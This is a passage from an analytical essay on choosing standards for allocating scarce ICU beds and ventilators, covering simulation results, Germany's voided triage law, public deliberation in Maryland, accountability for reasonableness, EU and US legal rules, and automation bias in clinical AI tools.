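The method accounts for how much the patients differ under each standard. Suppose only A and D need the bed, and the planner is 75% confident in the survival-benefit standard, which favours D. The method still ranks A first, because D's lead on survival benefit is small and A's lead on life-years is large.

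But as with any weighted score, the result depends on the scale, and neither standard comes with one. For example, suppose a planner is 57% confident in survival benefit and is choosing among all four patients. A gets the bed if the planner divides each measure by its highest value, but C gets it if the planner scores the worst patient on each measure 0 and the best 1.

With the 0-to-1 scale, a patient who could never get the bed can also affect who does. At 53% confidence, A gets the bed while B is waiting, but C gets it if B leaves the queue. B comes last on both measures, and B's departure matters only because it changes who counts as the worst patient on each one, which stretches the two scales by different amounts.

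A planner could avoid scales by following whichever standard seems most likely to be right, but then 51% confidence in a standard would have the same effect as 99%. Another option is a lottery weighted by the planner's confidence in each standard, which would give C a 57% chance and A a 43% chance. The view that patients should have equal chances is harder to include under any of these rules, because it concerns how the choice is made and doesn't score any patient above another.

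All these rules also need a number that survival records can't supply. A tool can calculate who gets the bed at 57% confidence, but it can't determine whether 57% is the right figure.

### Who picks the measures

When a tool shows results under several standards, someone has to choose which standards to include, and simulations of intensive care show how much that choice matters. Frej and colleagues describe one by Cao and Huang, who compared four ways of allocating scarce resources in an emergency: order of arrival, random selection, most seriously ill first and least seriously ill first. Treating the most seriously ill first led to the most deaths, and treating the least seriously ill first led to the fewest. Because deaths were the only measure, the comparison judged all four methods by a single standard, which was how few people died.

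The Rochester ventilator simulation used more measures. Giving priority to younger age bands saved more lives and more life-years than any other protocol. Herington and colleagues also counted lives saved among Black, Hispanic and White patients separately, and their figures allow at least two ways to add equality as a standard. The numbers below are extra lives saved per 1,000 patients compared with a lottery, when there is one ventilator for every two patients.

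| Protocol | All patients | Gap between the groups that gain most and least | Gain of the group that gains least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 29.1 | 139.8 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 101.5 | 7.7 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 32.4 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the comparison includes the gap between groups, New York's protocol is no longer dominated. Neither is the lottery, which has no gap because it saves no extra lives in any group. If equality means doing as much as possible for the group that gains least, using the SOFA score alone ranks first. A designer who showed the committee only one of these columns would steer it towards the protocol that does best in that column, even if every figure was right.

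Practical limits also narrow the menu. Papalexopoulos and colleagues concentrated on deaths on the waiting list partly because survival after a transplant is harder to predict from the data. That is sensible for accuracy, but it means an outcome can drop out of the debate because it is hard to predict. No display can include everything, but its designers can at least list the outcomes and standards they left out, and let users add one to see whether a dominated option returns to the menu.

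### At the bedside or in the policy

The case against a menu of standards is strongest when staff use it to choose between patients in front of them. Each of the four patients comes first under at least one respectable standard, so a triage officer who wanted to help one of them, perhaps a colleague, could pick a standard that gave that patient the bed. Kent and colleagues point out that when a forecast decides who gets a ventilator, patients gain from a more favorable score rather than a more accurate one. A menu would let the officer favor a patient without changing the score.

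Honest officers could also treat similar patients differently. If the officer on Monday counts life-years and the officer on Tuesday counts survival benefit, a patient like A would get the bed on Monday but lose it to a patient like C on Tuesday. The staff rota would in effect be a lottery, but without the known odds of Okada's lottery or its open draw when patients register. A family that asked for an explanation would learn that the outcome depended on who was on duty.

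The officer also has little time. With 30 patients waiting, five standards produce five lists of 30 names, and while patients deteriorate, the officer would have to settle a dispute that philosophers have not resolved. For much the same reason, Savulescu and colleagues recommended rough thresholds for emergencies.

All three problems are much smaller if only the people who write the policy see the results under several standards. They can compare the standards on past records months before a shortage, without knowing which patients will arrive, and commit to one. The bedside software then shows a single ranking. The chosen standard can combine rules, for example by using a lottery between patients who rank almost equally, as long as they write this into the policy in advance.

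Planning seems the better stage for showing most results under several standards, though a real shortage may differ from the simulated one. The choice of protocol affects fewer lives in a mild shortage, so a committee that had accepted an unpopular rule for a severe shortage might want a simpler one for a mild shortage. It could write both rules into the policy, with the level of shortage that triggers each. If the plan still proved wrong, planners could change it for everyone who arrived afterwards, but not for one patient. The software could also record whom the other standards would have chosen, without showing this to the officer on duty, so that a later review could identify patients who were refused care but would have received it under another standard.

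Having a committee choose the standard as policy doesn't solve the problem of who decides which standards it is shown. A biased selection may even do more harm at this level, because the committee's one choice then applies to every patient.

### Tests with clinicians

The lung tools had real users, and the committee adopted weights that the analysis had highlighted. This shows the tools were influential, but no second committee worked without them for comparison. Zilberstein and colleagues checked their results by asking each of the 26 respondents ten more questions, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers. Frej and colleagues asked three doctors how they would prefer to enter chances of survival, and all three felt more comfortable with words than numbers.

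None of these teams reports a trial in which some clinicians chose patients with a multi-standard output and others chose without one, so it is unclear whether such displays make clinicians more careful or just slower and less consistent. Walsh and colleagues rely on simulation because, they argue, comparing crisis triage policies on real patients would be unethical. Researchers could avoid that problem by using invented patients. They could randomly assign triage officers to see one ranking, five rankings or a ranking with a flag for disagreement, then measure how long the officers took and how often they agreed. To test for favouritism, they could describe one patient as a colleague in half of the cases and check whether officers switched to a standard that put that patient first.

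## Who should choose the standard, and by what procedure

A committee that compares standards before a shortage needs a way to choose its members and a way for people to challenge its decision. Bedside clinicians, triage teams, professional bodies, legislatures and the public have all shaped triage rules. Germany has relied on most of these groups since 2020, and in June 2026 its state health ministers were still seeking legal advice on who had the power to pass a triage law.

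### Bedside clinicians and triage teams

When nobody has chosen a standard, the clinician on duty has to choose one. Knochel, Schmolke and colleagues (2023) write in *Translating theories of justice into a practice model for triage* that in areas such as Bergamo in northern Italy, COVID-19 patients filled the hospitals before any reviewed guideline was available. Clinicians had no common criteria, so they resorted to contested ones such as age.

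Bedside choices vary in normal times too. Ramos and Forte (2021), in *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, cite studies in which hospitals refused up to 51% of the patients referred to intensive care. The decisions varied with the number of free beds and nonclinical factors such as personality. Doctors also have a duty to seek the best available treatment for their own patients, which is hard to reconcile with refusing some of them intensive care. They know more than anyone about a patient's condition, but that gives them no special authority on whether a 30-year-old should come before a 75-year-old.

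A triage team takes some of the burden of choosing between patients off the individual doctor. In 2020, Knochel and colleagues helped a Munich university hospital draw up a plan with three phases. In the first two, before beds run out, doctors assess every ICU patient in the same way and still base treatment only on what is good for that patient. In the third phase, a team of treating and non-treating intensive care specialists compares patients with one another, and medical ethicists must take part. The doctors had asked for the ethicists' support at that stage.

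Knochel and another group tested the plan in *Preparing for the worst-case scenario in a pandemic* (2022). Thirteen senior doctors rated the 53 adult patients in five ICUs as having a good, moderate or unfavourable chance of surviving. Each unit put forward the two patients with the worst outlook, and five teams then ranked those ten. Eight of the ten later died in hospital, so the doctors had correctly picked out a high-risk group, but the teams disagreed on how to rank the patients in it.

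All five teams applied the same standard, so their disagreement was mainly about forecasts. If the hospital had needed to free two beds, the choice of team could have determined which patients lost theirs. A forecasting tool would at least give every team the same ranking of patients.

### A standard from the medical profession

The Munich plan took its standard from a guideline that German societies for intensive care and medical ethics published in March 2020. The guideline gives priority to the patients most likely to leave hospital alive, regardless of how long or how well they might live afterwards. It rules out lotteries, order of arrival and priority for health workers, and it counts a disability or chronic illness only if that affects the patient's chance of surviving the current illness. Of the four invented patients, B would get the bed.

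The guideline's standard had to fit a constitution that forbids weighing one life against another. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the authorities shoot down a hijacked airliner to save a crowd on the ground. The court held that the state would have been treating the passengers as mere objects, even if they had only minutes left to live. Knochel and colleagues present the guideline as a mixture of equality and utility. Every patient has an equal right to be assessed, and the assessment then determines who gets treatment. Someone who takes the ban strictly could reply that a patient with a 40% chance of survival still loses the bed to one with a 60% chance in order to save more lives overall.

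Medical societies can write such a guideline within weeks and understand what doctors can predict, but nobody elected them. The Munich task force consisted of intensive care doctors, ethicists, lawyers and process managers. Knochel and colleagues explain that involving the public and vulnerable groups would have taken too long in an acute crisis, but concede that the national guideline might have carried less risk of discrimination if other people had helped write it.

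The Deutscher Behindertenrat, Germany's national alliance of disability organisations, makes a stronger complaint. Its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* argues that protecting people from discrimination is not a medical skill, so lawmakers must not leave the limits of triage to medical societies or individual doctors. This seems right about the choice of standard but is less convincing about forecasts, where doctors' training matters a great deal.

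### The German triage law and its fall

People with severe disabilities had taken the same complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court during the pandemic. In December 2021, the court held in *1 BvR 1541/20* that the legislature had failed in its duty to protect disabled people in triage, but left it free to choose how to do so. Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) sets out its main rules:

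- Doctors could decide only on a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty as such.
- They could not take a bed or machine from a patient already receiving treatment in order to give it to someone else.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- The hospital had to document the decision.

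The second rule reversed the 2020 guideline, which had given patients already in a bed and patients waiting for one equal claims. Agreeing on a principle as basic as human dignity did not produce agreement on the rule, because both sides could appeal to it. One side could say that dignity forbids sacrificing a patient to benefit another, and the other that it forbids favouring whoever arrived first.

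A ban on withdrawing treatment also limits the effect of the other rules. Suppose a full unit has 30 beds and patients stay ten days on average, so that a bed opens about every eight hours. A patient who needs a ventilator within the hour gets one only if a bed opens in that hour, and often no one else will be competing for it. In practice, the unit then treats patients in order of arrival. According to a 2024 article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site about constitutional law, the ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. It would make an allocation tool nearly irrelevant too. This fits the simulation of Germany's fourth wave, in which following the law led to some of the lowest survival rates.

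Fourteen doctors challenged the statute with their union's support, and on 23 September 2025 the court declared it void. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice, states that section 5c is incompatible with the freedom to practise an occupation. The Library of Congress explains that this freedom covers a doctor's choice of treatment, and that only a lawfully enacted statute can limit it. The federal parliament had no power to enact this one. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the court held that the federal power over infectious disease did not cover the rule because the rule dealt with the consequences of a pandemic instead of fighting it. Two of the eight judges dissented.

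The court did not decide whether the law's content was acceptable, so the ban on withdrawal could return. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the Ärztekammer Bremen, the regional medical association, welcomed the ruling as a defence of doctors' freedom to choose treatment. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a disability group, replies that this freedom must give way to the right to life and to protection from discrimination. It wants the ban reinstated, patient advocates in hospitals, and written records of the facts and assumptions behind each decision.

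The duty from 2021 remains, but it is uncertain who must carry it out. A critic on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had told "the legislature" to act and then, four years later, told it that it was not the legislature responsible. In December 2025, a member of Berlin's parliament asked which interim rules would apply in a new shortage. The state government's answer, in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025), named no rules and noted that Berlin had no such shortage at the time. It said that the states had the power to legislate and that all 16 should have the same rules.

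The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026) records that Germany's state health ministers agreed in June, with no votes against, that a law is needed to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. They also commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or it has to be a federal law.

Even the central phrase of the old law is in dispute. Doctors who follow the 2020 guideline use the chance of survival to rank patients. The Deutscher Behindertenrat treats it as a threshold, and would forbid comparing the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving. All four invented patients might pass that threshold, and the position paper doesn't explain how to choose between them. A developer could build a very accurate survival model for German hospitals without knowing whether they could legally rank patients by its output.

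### Asking the public in Maryland

Legislators can claim to speak for patients, but few voters have thought about how to allocate ventilators. In a public deliberation exercise, ordinary people get information and time to discuss a question before they give their views. Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2018) report one in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*. They held 15 half-day forums around Maryland with 324 participants, with separate forums for the general public and for health and disaster workers so that professionals would not dominate the discussion. Participants discussed six principles for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic, working in small groups with trained facilitators, and completed a survey before and after.

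Participants wanted short-term and long-term survival to come first, but not to be the only considerations. Many of their views matched expert recommendations. The most important difference was about taking a ventilator away from a patient as opposed to never providing one, an issue on which German doctors and lawmakers also disagreed. People willing to spend half a day discussing ventilators may not be typical, but the exercise shows that members of the public can discuss the problem in detail and that experts cannot assume the public will agree with them.

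Maryland's planners drew on these forums for their protocol, which saved the fewest extra lives of the five compared in the Rochester simulation by Herington and colleagues. The participants could not have known this, because the simulation came years later. Some might have changed their minds, while others might have accepted the loss to avoid ranking people by age. A future forum would be more informative if participants saw simulated results for several standards before giving their views.

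A forum also cannot bind a hospital. A legislature can, and voters can remove its members, so it has the best claim to choose the standard. But a majority can neglect a minority, as the German court found in 2021. Forums, disability groups and courts can limit that risk. Medical societies are better placed to turn the standard into clinical criteria, and triage teams to apply them. However, legislatures may be slow or unwilling to act, and a hospital that is filling up cannot wait for them.

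### Accountability for reasonableness

When people cannot agree on a standard, they can still judge whether a decision was made in a way they could accept, even if they would have chosen differently. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this approach, which they called accountability for reasonableness, and first applied it in the 1990s to American health insurers that refused to pay for treatments. Ramos and Forte set out its four conditions, and each has consequences for an allocation tool.

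| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for an allocation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and the reasons for them are public | Publish the target, time horizon, weights and cut-offs, with a reason for each |
| Relevance | The reasons rest on evidence and on principles that people seeking fair terms of cooperation consider relevant | Justify every fact about a patient that affects the ranking |
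| Appeals | People can dispute decisions, and planners revise the policy when new evidence or arguments emerge | Let patients correct errors, and review the tool on a fixed schedule |
| Enforcement | Public or voluntary regulation ensures that the other three conditions hold | Give an outside body access to the tool and its records |

Publicity is harder to achieve than it looks. OPTN publishes its weights for donor lungs, but readers cannot tell from them what effect its new distance scale has. A company may also refuse to disclose its model. Relevance is hard to establish for tools trained on past decisions, because there may be nobody who can give a reason for a pattern that the software found in the records.

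Appeals must be decided within minutes when a patient needs a ventilator. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy therefore lets families dispute how the triage team calculated a score, but not the framework behind it. That is reasonable during a shortage, since a bedside debate about fair innings would delay everyone's care. Objections to the standard then need another route, before or after the shortage.

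Ramos and Forte applied the conditions to the rules on ICU admission that Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine issued in 2016. The rules set five levels of priority, and a patient who needs only close monitoring can rank above one who needs life support but is unlikely to recover. Hospitals must share their own protocols with medical staff and health managers, but the rules do not mention patients or relatives, and they provide no way to challenge a decision. Ramos and Forte still conclude that the rules satisfy the approach in general terms, partly because the council can revise them. This seems generous, because a later revision does not help a patient whom the ICU has already refused.

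In *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* (2008), the philosopher Alex Friedman raises the more basic problem that people also disagree about which reasons are relevant. Someone who believes in fair innings considers age relevant to who gets a bed, while John Harris does not. If a committee uses only reasons that everyone accepts, it may have too few left to choose between patients. If it dismisses anyone who rejects its reasons as not fair-minded, the relevance condition can't rule out any reason the committee wants to use. This adds to Heinrichs's complaint that acceptable reasons can still have unfair effects.

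Friedman's objection is convincing against the relevance condition, which can rule out bribery or racial prejudice but cannot settle disputes between serious standards. The other three conditions, however, do not depend on agreement about reasons. A person who thinks age should not count is still better off with a published rule, a way to correct errors and an outside check. Studies that Ramos and Forte cited found that people generally see the process as fair and legitimate. A legislature can then settle the remaining disputes by vote.

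### What the law requires

European Union law regulates the software more than the standard. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that Annex III of the AI Act lists triaging emergency healthcare patients and evaluating emergency calls as high-risk uses of AI. The word "emergency" fits a queue in an emergency department better than a choice between two patients on a ward, so it is arguable whether the list covers tools that allocate ICU beds. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for the high-risk categories in 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not exempt a system from the high-risk class under the draft.

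A tool can also count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Freyer and colleagues note that software supporting clinical decisions in an ICU is usually in device class IIa or higher, which brings it within the Act's high-risk rules.

An amendment to the EU AI Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for products such as medical devices start in August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. It also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, but only if the high-risk system used is listed in Annex III. A patient's right to an explanation could therefore depend on whether lawyers classify the tool as emergency triage or only as a medical device.

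None of these duties settles whether a hospital should save the most lives or the most life-years. American civil rights law comes closer. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act that covers hospitals receiving federal money. These hospitals may not deny a disabled person treatment because they believe that person's life has less value, or limit a disabled person's access to care by using any measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. A triage score based on quality-adjusted life-years would probably break that rule.

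Another 2024 rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper charts as well as machine-learning models. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left those on tools in place. Because the rule covers age, a hospital that ranked patients by age band would take a legal risk, even though that protocol saved the most lives in Rochester.

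The department has also negotiated changes to triage plans. In 2020, after a complaint from disability groups, Utah stopped using long-term life expectancy in its plan and allowed adjustments to the SOFA score for patients whose disabilities would raise it. Federal officials helped move the state away from counting life-years without a vote on which standard was best.

### How much control people keep

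Laws and guidelines usually promise that a person will make the final decision, but that means little if the person nearly always does what the software recommends. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American clinicians made diagnoses from written cases based on the records and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which part of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model.

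Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for classifying breast scans, some of them wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

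Clinicians sometimes ignore computer advice. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that doctors dismissed 49% to 96% of prescription warnings. Many such alerts are trivial, and doctors learn to click past them. American transplant staff likewise placed many lungs outside the official order. People may follow advice when they cannot easily judge it and ignore it when it gets in the way of their work, but neither habit amounts to control. These studies concern diagnosis and prescribing, so they are only indirect evidence about triage, where doctors would face more time pressure and might welcome sharing the blame.

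Overriding the tool more often would not necessarily help. Suppose a tool makes 100 choices between two patients, and 90 of them match the agreed standard. A triage officer who accepts every choice makes ten mistakes. Another officer reverses half of the ten wrong choices but also one in ten of the right ones. That leaves five wrong choices in place and adds nine new ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. To improve on the tool, the officer needs information that the tool lacks.

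A policy can allow an officer to override the tool to correct its forecast, for example when the officer knows that a blood result is out of date or that a patient has always had difficulty speaking. It can also forbid overrides that replace the public standard with a private one, such as moving a young mother up the list because her death would be especially sad. To enforce this distinction, a hospital would have to record the tool's ranking, the officer's choice and the reason for any difference. Reviewers could then check whether overrides favoured certain groups, and whether an officer who never made one was really looking at the patients. Families could also use these records in an appeal.

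### Whether a machine should ever select who lives

Some people would reject even a well-supervised tool because they think a machine should never select who lives. One argument for this view concerns responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it well enough to be fairly held responsible. A family would then have nobody to blame for a wrongful refusal. Another argument is that it violates a person's dignity to die because of a calculation by something that does not understand death.

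The argument about responsibility is strong against a language model that chooses its own priorities, or a tool that copies unexplained patterns from old admissions. It is much weaker against software that applies a published rule, because the people who adopted the rule and the staff who entered the data can answer for what they did.

The argument that a computer offends dignity because it does not understand death would also rule out the lottery that New York's guidelines already call for between patients with the same triage colour. A defender can reply that a lottery treats people as equals while a score ranks them, but a triage team using the same score ranks them too. The German court in the airliner case objected to sacrificing some people for others, and that objection would apply whether a minister or a computer gave the order. The offence to dignity may therefore lie in weighing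 lives, which doctors would still do if they replaced the computer.

Refusing to use a tool can also cause deaths. If a model forecast survival better than the Munich teams, excluding it would mean that some patients died because a less accurate method ranked them lower. Those patients would have a fair complaint, and it would matter little to them that a human had made the mistake.

There is still a good reason to involve a person, because a family may want someone to listen, check the facts and explain a refusal. A doctor can do this while software ranks the patients. But the doctor can explain the refusal honestly only if the hospital lets them see which rule the software applied and which facts determined the patient's rank.
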